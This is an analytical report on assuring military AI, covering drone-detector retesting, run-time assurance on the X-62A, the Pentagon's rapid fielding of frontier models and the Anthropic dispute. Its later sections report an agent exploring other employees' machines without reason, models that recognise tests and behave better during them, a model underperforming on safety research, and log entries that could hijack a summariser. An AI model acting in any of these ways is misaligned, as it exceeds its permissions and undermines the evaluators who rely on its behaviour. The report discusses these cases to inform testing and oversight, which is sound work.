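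The seven-day rule also allows delay, because a company that took two months to decide that a fault was material could still report it on time. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a broader bill that Gillibrand introduced in June, has a stricter test. Its seven days start when the company discovers behaviour that official guidance lists, or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. The bill would also require a reporting clause in every Pentagon contract for a frontier model, whatever the contract's value.

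The October bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that what seems to be the same measure is part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which is probably its best route into law. The House has considered different approaches. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would have the Pentagon issue only voluntary guidance on insider threats. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* proposes a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

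### Trade secrets and cost

A supplier's training data and parameters may be most of what it has to sell. If the army can pass them to another firm for retraining, the supplier may have funded a competitor. Karner and colleagues report that a start-up may be unable to take on a defence project if it can't keep the intellectual property in its own tool, or if funding may end after a pilot. CSIS wants stronger rights for the MOD, but also a review of how existing terms treat intellectual property that small firms bring to a contract. Large suppliers can press for terms of their own, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces may use its models.

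These objections apply much more to some clauses than to others. The army can test a finished detector on secret images without seeing its parameters, so trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse a test. Inspecting the training data exposes something valuable, but an assessor bound by confidentiality could do it at the supplier's offices. Escrow protects both sides if the third party may release the copies only in stated circumstances, such as bankruptcy. Incident reports could reveal weaknesses to competitors, but Gillibrand's June bill would require the Pentagon to protect trade secrets in them.

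The cost of evidence is harder to negotiate away, because somebody has to pay it. If each test flight costs £1,000, a full retest of the detector on 103 vehicles, with a separate flight for each, costs £103,000. Retesting after monthly updates would cost more than £1.2 million a year. A small firm could not afford that, and if the army pays, it has a reason to accept fewer updates.

Suppliers can also charge heavily for the right to use a model. Officials on the US Army's XM-30 combat vehicle programme told GAO about proposals to license targeting AI for around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused and is looking for cheaper terms. Buyers can ask bidders to price data rights, retests and licences separately, and usually get better prices while several suppliers are still competing for the contract.

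## Monitoring, updates and renewed approval after fielding

A contract can give the army the right to retest the drone detector, but someone still has to decide when to do so. Approval rests on evidence about one version of the model in one set of conditions, and that evidence is no longer enough when the seasons change, the enemy adapts or the developers retrain the model. Even a new processor on the drone can affect how the model performs, so the MOD requires teams to demonstrate satisfactory performance again after substantive changes to the system that hosts the AI.

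### Conditions outside the ODD

Under JSP 936, teams must monitor whether a system in service is still operating inside its ODD and whether its performance is still acceptable. The MOD lets each project decide how often to make both checks.

Some limits are easy to check. A clock, a map and an altimeter can show whether the drone is flying in daylight, over approved ground, and low enough for a truck to span 20 pixels. To detect snow or fog, a monitor can compare each frame's colours and textures with those of the training images and warn the analyst when they differ too much. This works much better for scenery than for targets, because snow changes most of the frame, while a steel cage on a turret may change only a few dozen pixels. A monitor sensitive enough to detect the cage would give warnings constantly.

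### Measuring performance without the answers

Analysts find false alarms quickly because they check every box the detector draws. Missed vehicles are harder to count because nobody knows about a tank that both the detector and the analyst overlooked. The MOD recommends that an expert do extra checks on the output of AI that supports important or risky decisions. To find tanks the detector missed, the expert would have to watch the video again, because those tanks have no boxes.

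Suppose a second analyst watches a month of recordings without the detector's boxes and finds 150 vehicles. The detector found 120 of these, or 80%, and another 40 that the second analyst missed. If the two miss vehicles independently, the detector's true detection rate is about 80% and there were about 200 vehicles. But a net that hides a tank from the detector may also hide it from a person. Together the two found 190 vehicles, so the estimate of 200 implies that only 10 escaped both. If 60 did, there were 250 vehicles and the detector found 64% of them.

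Patrols and later imagery can show whether the drone's detector was right, though often weeks late and only for some places. The army can check the same day by parking its own vehicles along the drone's route, but it can't test the detector on the enemy's newest tank this way. A fall in the detector's confidence scores may give early warning of errors, but the scores can stay high when it misidentifies things unlike its training data.

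### When to act, and how

Suppose the detector found 95% of vehicles when the army approved it, and the army can now check its output against ground truth for 100 independent vehicles a month. If the army investigates whenever the detector misses more than ten of them, it will investigate needlessly in about 1% of months while the detection rate stays at 95%. If the rate falls to 85%, the army has a 90% chance of noticing in the first month.

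If the army had true answers for only 20 vehicles a month, it could investigate after more than three misses in a month and keep a similar rate of needless investigations. But it would then have only a 35% chance each month of noticing the fall to 85%, so noticing it would take nearly three months on average.

The quickest response is to restrict the detector's use. If most of the misses are in woodland, a commander can stop using it there the same day. Withdrawing it altogether is safe only if analysts can still search by eye, and the MOD considers it essential that training include difficult cases that force people back to their earlier way of working. Retraining the detector takes longest and produces a new version to test.

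An automatic withdrawal rule could also help the enemy. If the detector shuts down after a burst of false alarms, the enemy could use cheap decoys to trigger a shutdown just before an attack. The MOD tells teams to consider how a system should fail when an enemy pushes it outside its ODD, including whether it should stop safely or keep operating.

### An update that improves the average

Suppose tanks fitted with cages appear, the army collects images of them, and the supplier retrains the detector. Testers run the old and new versions on the same stored images of 1,000 independent vehicles that neither version has trained on.

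| Vehicles | Number | Old version found | New version found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trucks | 600 | 546 (91%) | 576 (96%) |
| Tanks without cages | 200 | 184 (92%) | 190 (95%) |
| Tanks with cages | 100 | 50 (50%) | 85 (85%) |
| Other armoured vehicles | 100 | 92 (92%) | 78 (78%) |
| All | 1,000 | 872 (87.2%) | 929 (92.9%) |

The update brings the detector back above its 90% requirement, but it now misses 22 of the other armoured vehicles, up from 8. The specification sets its 80% floor for each combination of terrain and light, not for each class of vehicle, so the new version could still meet every written requirement.

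This can happen because all the classes share the same parameters, so changing those parameters to recognise cages also changes how the model responds to everything else. In severe cases, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting, a model loses much of what it had learned. After an update, the MOD requires tests of both new and existing behaviours to rule this out. One method is regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working.

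Testers can compare the two versions vehicle by vehicle. For example, the new version might miss 17 armoured vehicles that the old one found, and find 3 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad would occur by chance about once in 800 comparisons. But if testers check twelve vehicle types separately, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the checks are independent. They should therefore repeat the test on fresh images when a result looks suspicious.

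Regression tests can reveal losses only in conditions that the stored images cover. They also don't show how analysts will react. An analyst who has learned to trust the old version on armoured vehicles may trust the new one too. The MOD requires teams to involve users in testing after retraining. Before anyone uses a retrained model, the risk owner must also have suitable access to information about its known errors and weaknesses. For this update, that should include the result for armoured vehicles, because the overall score does not show it.

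### Agreeing changes in advance

JSP 936 requires procedures for keeping assurance up to date when a team intends to modify its AI, but Part 1 does not set out how much retesting each kind of change needs. The army and the supplier could settle this before the first update. Their change plan might look like this:

| Change | What to retest | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New processor, same model | Stored images on both processors, and timing | Engineering staff |
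| More training images of listed vehicles | All stored images, a fresh unseen set, and a short trial with analysts | The risk owner, against agreed limits |
| New vehicle type or terrain | All of the above, plus flights in the new conditions | The risk owner, after a new risk rating |
| Boxes sent straight to gunners | Everything, with a new assurance case | Whoever the new rating requires |

Testers should rerun the full set of stored images after any retraining, because that is cheap. The plan saves money mainly on flights.

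Testers need enough data to tell whether an update stays within the agreed limits. Suppose the plan forbids performance on any class from falling by more than five percentage points. If the old and new versions score equally on 100 vehicles but disagree about ten of them, the 95% interval for the difference is about six points either way, so testers can't rule out a forbidden drop. With 400 vehicles and the same disagreement rate, the interval shrinks to about three points either way.

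The plan should also require a comparison of each update with the version the army originally approved. If the rule only limited each monthly update to being two points worse than the previous one, a class could lose 12 points in six months without breaking it.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance can keep some properties assured however often the learned model changes, because a conventional monitor overrides the learned controller at set limits.

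Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system of this kind for a fighter jet. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a safety function h that is zero or more while the aircraft is within its limits, and a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. For an altitude floor, h could be the jet's height above the floor. The system repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately, and calculates

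H = min(lowest h during the manoeuvre, h_b at the end),

where h_b is zero or more if the manoeuvre ends in a state from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. While H is zero or more, the aircraft has a safe way out. A jet 300 feet above the floor has a positive h, but if it is diving too steeply to level off in time, H is already negative. The system therefore acts early, mixing in more of the backup manoeuvre as H approaches zero.

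The guarantee is that an aircraft with a safe way out will keep one, whatever the learned controller commands. It depends on accurate sensors, correctly stated limits, and an aircraft that behaves like the model. Engineers could therefore retrain the controller every day without losing their evidence about the altitude floor.

In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues flew the system through 14 test points over five flights, with a human pilot trying to break its limits. It kept the jet above its altitude floor and out of a forbidden area. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the jet's actuators did not follow commands instantly or exactly as modelled. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a similar system supervising a neural network, but only in simulation. Even if the 14 test points had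 been random trials, they would have ruled out only failure rates above 19%, so confidence in the system rests mostly on the proof and the aircraft model.

Target recognition has no equivalent of h, because instruments can measure altitude and speed but not whether there is a tank under a net. A monitor that could determine this would itself be a better detector. The Department of Defense suggests that a monitor could check whether the input or output falls outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. These checks identify unusual cases, but a model can also be wrong about a case that looks ordinary.

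The backup is weaker too, because an analyst searching by eye also misses tanks. Run-time assurance can still limit the damage from a recognition error, for example by keeping a munition inside a set area regardless of what its recognition system detects.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software. An AI system flew it on 9 December 2022, and less than two hours later the jet took off again to test a completely different one, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023). Engineers could change the software on the aircraft, use the aircraft as a ground simulator, and fly again within hours.

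Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Shield AI, one of the developers, said in an interview for The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that in one four-week period the team changed more than 30,000 lines and adjusted up to 8 million parameters in each AI agent. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory on the project, coordinated changes to the agents, control laws and other components for every flight test.

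The safety system stayed the same. It monitors more than 200 limits, and when the jet approaches one, it disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Engineers had proven the system in the late 1990s, and the school's chief test pilot told The Air Current that leaving it unchanged was "hugely important". Doing so let the team treat the AI as completely unproven and still rate every flight test as low risk.

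In September 2023 the AI flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, with the two jets coming within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during these fights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The Pentagon had not said who won when DefenseScoop published *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), so the announcement was better evidence of safe testing than of combat skill. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) had reported some differences from simulation in the first flights, but no major problems.

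Testing has since moved on to harder tasks. The Aviationist (2026) reported in February that Lockheed Martin said its engineers tested updates "in hours" during trials of an AI that evades missiles. In April 2026 an AI agent used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. By July an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 with its core software unchanged and a pilot aboard who could take over with a switch, according to DARPA (2026).

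Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, analysed the hazards of testing learned agents on the XQ-58A combat drone, which has no pilot aboard to take over. They assumed that the AI could do anything at any time, and judged the drone's safeguards "effective but imperfect". The limiters capped the size of each command but could not stop unsafe combinations of commands or growing oscillations. Testers could not easily change the bounds at which the drone disabled the AI, so they could check this mechanism only by flying up to the real limits. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and the "autonomy mode" signal did not always mean that the AI was in control.

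### Continuous approval or fixed releases

The X-62A team could change its software quickly because research flights did not need a fixed version. Once a system is in service, the approver can either approve each release separately or approve a process for making and testing updates and let the team issue them when they are ready.

Fast updates can be a safety requirement. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon, its reviewers must see evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Tanks fitted with cages could also do a lot of damage if the army has to wait six months for the next release.

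Frequent updates leave little time to learn about any one version. Suppose the army can check a detector against 20 confirmed vehicles a month, and the detector misses none. After one month, the results support only the claim that this version misses less than 14% of vehicles. After six months without an update, they support a claim of less than 2.5%. The MOD does not require any particular development cycle, but it warns that design quality can decline when developers start on new releases while earlier ones are still under test.

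For the drone detector, scheduled releases with a fast route for urgent repairs are probably better, because an analyst can compensate for some of its weaknesses between releases. Continuous approval makes more sense for a learned flight controller constrained by fixed, verified limits, although those limits protect the aircraft and do not ensure that the mission succeeds. In both cases the army should keep the previous version ready to reload. Reverting the detector would restore its performance on other armoured vehicles within minutes, but it would again miss half the caged tanks.

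## Frontier models in US military service and the pressure to field them fast

The army in the drone example can decide how often to accept a new version of its detector. Buyers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have less control because companies build these models mainly for civilian customers and replace them every few months. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has wanted to be able to field each new model within 30 days of its public release.

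### Office work and targets in Iran

In December 2025 the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chat models to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The ChatGPT version helps with unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as travel forms.

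All three products have clearance at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. That clearance covers how well the hosting protects the data, not whether the model's output is accurate, for example when it calculates how much fuel a convoy needs.

Military use of Claude, Anthropic's model, started earlier and went further. The Pentagon began using it in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through the Maven targeting system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. It also cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

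A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. At ten minutes per target, checking the first day's list would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Careful review was therefore possible if Central Command assigned enough people. The counts do not show whether it did, or how many targets were mistakes. Maven also uses image-recognition models, so the counts do not measure Claude's contribution separately.

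In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", as Vincent reported. Some of the eight are better known for chips or cloud computing than for frontier models. Anthropic was not among them. Before these agreements, by Kane and Chaudhry's count, only one frontier AI vendor was authorised for the most highly classified networks.

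### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that it accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. These dates come from *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion on the blog Bot Mutiny.

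The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, said in its statement that a company embedded in military systems cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic told the courts that the Pentagon was punishing it for keeping its safety limits. Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon called Claude a risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

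Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes, and the courts disagreed. In late August a federal district judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a risk covered by the supply-chain law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former officials, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

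Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Claude by 10 September and expected to move the rest by October, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

The dispute affects assurance in two ways. First, a supplier's limits on use work a little like an ODD, because they mark out uses the supplier does not vouch for. If the contract allows any lawful use, the Pentagon has to find out for itself where the model is good enough, since the model can do badly at a lawful use. Second, the removal order set a deadline for replacing Claude that was not based on how long it takes to test a replacement. Whatever commanders had learned about Claude's mistakes is weak evidence about another company's model.

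### The January strategy and the June memorandum

The demand for lawful-use contracts comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. The memorandum requires CDAO, the department's AI office, to agree with vendors on a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed" within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026). This wording requires the Pentagon to be able to adopt new models within 30 days, although Kane and Chaudhry describe it as a requirement to adopt them.

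Hegseth set no accuracy test for new models to pass in those 30 days, but he did order benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers. CDAO must report monthly on how fast its main projects deploy AI, and funding decisions will depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. Usage can rise even when a model makes mistakes, if its users don't notice them.

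President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The two documents have somewhat different aims.

| Subject | January strategy | NSPM-11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New models | Ready to field within 30 days of public release | Broadly available "without delay", with no number of days |
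| Testing | Listed among the "blockers" to rapid fielding | Required, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| Suppliers' limits | "Any lawful use" wording in AI contracts within 180 days | No company may be able to block or degrade a system, or change it materially without approval |
| Exceptions | A monthly board can waive non-statutory requirements | Agencies can keep a supplier that repeatedly breaks the policy for up to a year |

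The strategy's Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, cannot waive the operational test director's report on a major weapon, because a law requires the report. On a plain reading, the board could waive Manual 5000.101, which sets the rules for operational testing of AI, because the manual is only Pentagon policy.

The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board. CDAO, which oversees responsible AI across the Pentagon, has also reported to this under secretary since August 2025. The same official is therefore responsible for fielding AI quickly, checking that it is trustworthy and waiving the checks. The operational test director is outside this chain of command but has about half as many staff as before.

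NSPM-11's assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Robustness here includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. That is stricter than the drone's specification, which only requires the detector to warn the analyst when it leaves its ODD. But the memorandum doesn't set the level, so in practice each agency can choose its own.

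The ban on material changes without approval could help testers more. Without it, a company that updates its models through the cloud could replace a model that staff tested last week. The ban also makes the 30-day aim harder to meet, because someone in government has to approve each change.

NSPM-11 gave the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence until 3 October to submit standard test methods to the White House. They need to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. The published text sets no deadline for deploying new models, although Kane and Chaudhry write that it requires deployment within a month. They also write that it names no office responsible for assurance. It does assign the test methods to named officials, but they are right that it puts no single office in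 charge of assurance and sets aside no money for it.

### Evaluation before fielding

Neither Manual 5000.101 nor the guidebook on developmental testing covers generative AI yet, so a team that wants to field a chat model will find no procedures in them for testing it. CDAO has worked on a separate toolkit for generative AI, and in March 2026 the Pentagon issued a request for an evaluation system.

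In January 2025 CDAO published results from a red-team exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on two medical tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. The participants reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. As with other red-team results, this total does not measure how often the models fail.

In October 2026 GAO reported on how the Pentagon carries out its responsible AI policy. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI as of February. CDAO's Responsible AI Division had the job of building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring while streamlining the rules. By February it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

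The council that coordinates this work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials told GAO that they had other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts that four parts of the Pentagon said that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staffing problem.

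GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Ten selected cases are weak evidence about the other 368, and not all ten involved frontier models.

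Thirty days may be enough to test a chat model for office work if there are enough testers. To support a claim that the model gets fewer than 1% of answers wrong on one kind of task, testers need 299 independent answers without an error, so twenty kinds of task would need 5,980. If an expert can mark four answers an hour, that is about 1,500 hours of work, or a month for nine people. Three people could finish only six kinds of task in that time.

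These figures are optimistic, because a single error would mean collecting more answers. If GenAI.mil's three suppliers each released a new model every three months, the nine people would also have to start again every month. Someone would have to mark the answers, though not necessarily the staff of the Responsible AI Division. However many testers there are, a month is too short to learn whether users stop checking the answers once they get used to the model.

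### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Because models improve quickly, a force that uses last year's model could plausibly face an enemy with this year's, and its staff could have better tools at home than at work. But neither the strategy nor the unclassified text of NSPM-11 gives evidence of what rivals have fielded, or estimates either of the risks Hegseth compares.

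The balance between those risks also depends on the use. The Pentagon loses little if it waits two months for a better model to fill in travel forms, or if the model makes mistakes on them. When a model helps choose targets, both delay and error can kill people. A single 30-day aim for all uses does not account for this difference.

Supporters also expect the armed forces to learn by using the models. Hegseth wants to give AI to operators, collect their feedback within days and update the models faster than an enemy can adapt. Users find faults that testers miss, and the X-62A team showed that frequent changes can be safe. But the X-62A had a proven safety system and a pilot ready to take over. A staff officer reading a fluent but wrong summary has no comparable safeguard, and can report only the errors they notice.

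The public evidence that these tools help is thin. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, credits AI with greatly reducing the time needed to write mandatory reports to Congress. There were about 1,400 of these in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, so the saving could be large. Michael's claim does not address the accuracy of the reports or the time congressional staff spend checking them.

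The argument about old barriers has better support, since even Kane and Chaudhry say many were long overdue for removal. For example, Hegseth wants parts of the Pentagon to accept each other's security authorisations. A second review of the same software on the same kind of network takes time and may reveal little. Testing how a model handles a new task produces new evidence, but the strategy lists both kinds of check as blockers. In a speech quoted by Air University, Hegseth said barriers in testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks".

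Reorganisation may also have helped. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, says that moving the office under the research and engineering chief lets it work much faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Some analysts had warned that the move could sideline the office's AI work. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work to new suppliers in about six months, which supports its argument for having several suppliers.

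### The case for evaluating first

Kane and Chaudhry accept the need for wide adoption but argue that the Pentagon has removed barriers without building the capacity to evaluate what it fields. Generative models do many tasks and change constantly, whereas older military AI did one task and stayed the same. In their view, the May agreements multiplied the number of suppliers, but the Pentagon did not add test facilities, staff or lawyers to match.

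GAO's staffing figure, which predates the May agreements, fits this argument, as does its earlier finding that some federal officials had trouble getting access to data scientists and other experts who could judge AI companies' bids. Neither shows that a particular model went into service untested. The companies run their own tests, and the Pentagon may have classified results.

Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test of how often models invent facts, as evidence that the models are unreliable. Frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and in the worst case invented details 94% of the time when asked about things that do not exist. These figures need care because the benchmark dates from April 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Answering from memory is also harder than summarising a supplied document. The wide range does support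 Kane and Chaudhry's point that reliability varies from task to task, which is a reason to test each intended use separately.

They also argue that a model looks authoritative when it presents ranked targets with precise coordinates, and that people tend to defer to automated advice. Kane and Chaudhry expect the opposite failure too, in which operators who meet unexplained errors stop trusting the model and work around it. If they are right, skipping evaluation would make adoption slower as well as riskier. This is the critics' best answer to the case for speed, because the Pentagon can accept it without valuing caution over winning. The research on deference is extensive, but it does not show how often either failure happens with Claude or GenAI.mil.

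They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its leading AI projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August. Those demonstrations would have been the most direct evidence for learning by use. Missing the deadline leaves the strategy's main claim without public support, though it does not mean that the projects are failing.

Other critics worry more about what the models will do when they work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Testing a model's accuracy would not settle that objection, since accurate surveillance can still be unlawful. Vincent mentions research suggesting that models acting as military decision-makers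 lean towards rapid escalation under time pressure, which is a reason to test their behaviour in simulated crises as well as their factual accuracy.

Central Command could settle part of this argument with its own records of the Iran campaign. Suppose analysts randomly sampled 100 of the first day's targets and found five that should not have been on the list. The true error rate would probably lie between 1.6% and 11.3%. Analysts could then check a similar sample of targets that people had chosen without Claude, to see whether the model had made targeting more or less accurate. They could also test Claude's replacement on the same 100 cases before relying on it, and the test would take days rather than months.

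## Whether defence assurance methods work on general-purpose frontier models

Central Command could test Claude's replacement on 100 old cases because choosing targets is a defined task and analysts can check the answers. But the model itself isn't limited to one task. The same version may also be used to fill in travel forms, translate intercepted calls and look for flaws in software, and its developer may not have planned for any of these uses. Defence assurance starts from a stated use, so its methods may not work without one.

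### An ODD for a model or for a deployment

Suppose the army buys a frontier model both to summarise helicopter maintenance logs for engineers and to act as a general agent that carries out staff officers' instructions on the army's networks.

| Part of the specification | Log summariser | General agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Summarise one helicopter's log for the past 30 days and list every open defect | Whatever an officer asks |
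| Inputs | English entries from the maintenance database | Any document, message or web page it can reach |
| Tools | None | Email, databases, a web browser and a program that runs code |
| User | A qualified engineer, who also has the full log | Any staff officer |
| Performance | Fewer than 1% of summaries leave out a safety-related defect | No single measure covers every request |
| Behaviour outside the ODD | Show the log without a summary | Undefined, because nothing is clearly outside |

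The summariser has a usable operational design domain (ODD), and parts of it are easier to enforce than the drone detector's. Ordinary software can confirm that an entry came from the maintenance database, whereas the drone needs a monitor that can recognise snow. The agent's column contains almost nothing that testers can use. A list of prohibited uses would help a little, but it would leave every other use inside the ODD.

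*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a critique from the AI Now Institute, compares the problem to type certification in aviation, where a regulator approves a particular design under specific airworthiness requirements. There is no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle. By the same reasoning, an operational design domain (ODD) can describe a model's deployment but not the model itself.

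A narrow deployment still contains the whole model. If a log entry reads like an instruction, the summariser might follow it instead of summarising it. The summariser has no tools, so the worst result is a bad summary, but the army still has to test it on strange entries.

### Which tasks a failure rate describes

The summariser's failure rate is measured on the army's own logs. If testers draw 299 logs at random and no summary leaves out a safety-related defect, they can claim a failure rate below 1% with the usual 95% confidence. Checking the summaries would take an engineer about 50 hours, at ten minutes each. The logs should come from different helicopters where possible, since one aircraft's logs tend to repeat the same faults.

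Nobody has a list of the agent's future tasks to sample from. Testers could use a published benchmark, but its score would measure performance on tasks its designers chose. They could also sample the supplier's real traffic, but that would reflect the average customer's use. If one conversation in 5,000 concerns aircraft maintenance, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about two.

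Real traffic does provide far more test cases than aircraft testers can collect. Suppose a company's models carry out 100 million tasks a day, and a random sample of 3 million contains no serious failure. That supports a failure rate below one in a million for that kind of traffic. No flight-test programme could afford enough flights to support such a claim. But a rate of one in a million would still mean 100 serious failures a day. The company would also need software to judge the 3 million results. If that software misses half of all failures, the sample supports only a rate below two in a million, and if it always misses one kind of failure, the sample provides no evidence about that kind.

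### Monitoring after release

Kane and Chaudhry call the traditional "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete for generative models. The army can regression-test the summariser in the same way as the drone detector, using stored logs instead of stored images, and record the omissions that engineers report.

Parts of defence assurance also work for AI agents. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of its own internal tasks in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions (ones that went against what its users wanted). The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and started exploring other live machines without a good reason, including some belonging to other employees.

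This is regression testing of the monitor. Replaying known cases shows that the monitor catches more of the failures OpenAI already knew about, but it can't show how many new kinds of failure the monitor would miss.

Fixed limits can also be used on general-purpose models. A read-only database account prevents an agent from deleting records through that account, whatever it tries, much as the fighter's safety system kept the aircraft above a minimum altitude. But no account setting can prevent an agent from writing a misleading briefing.

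### Models that recognise tests

The sampling calculations are invalid if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Until 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

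Suppose a model passes 299 tests of its behaviour, but it recognised 80% of them as tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. Only about 60 of the tests measure its ordinary behaviour, and they support a failure rate below 4.9% rather than below 1%. If it recognised all of them, the results put no upper limit on its ordinary failure rate. Testers usually don't know what share of the tests a model recognised, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

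Tests of ability have a related problem, because a model may do worse than it could. The weekly newsletter *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks an ability or that it did not use it, whereas a model that completes a dangerous task in a test clearly can do it. When a model recognises that it is being tested, this therefore weakens evidence that it is safe much more than evidence that it is dangerous.

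Testers can make tests more realistic, look for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and compare test results with the model's behaviour in service. The comparison is probably the most useful, but it comes too late to inform the initial release decision.

### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A safety case for an aircraft depends on knowing what the aircraft is for. A developer of a frontier model can do without a stated use by arguing that the model could not cause a certain kind of catastrophe however people used it. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published a template for such an "inability argument" about cyberattacks. The example below is invented but follows the usual steps.

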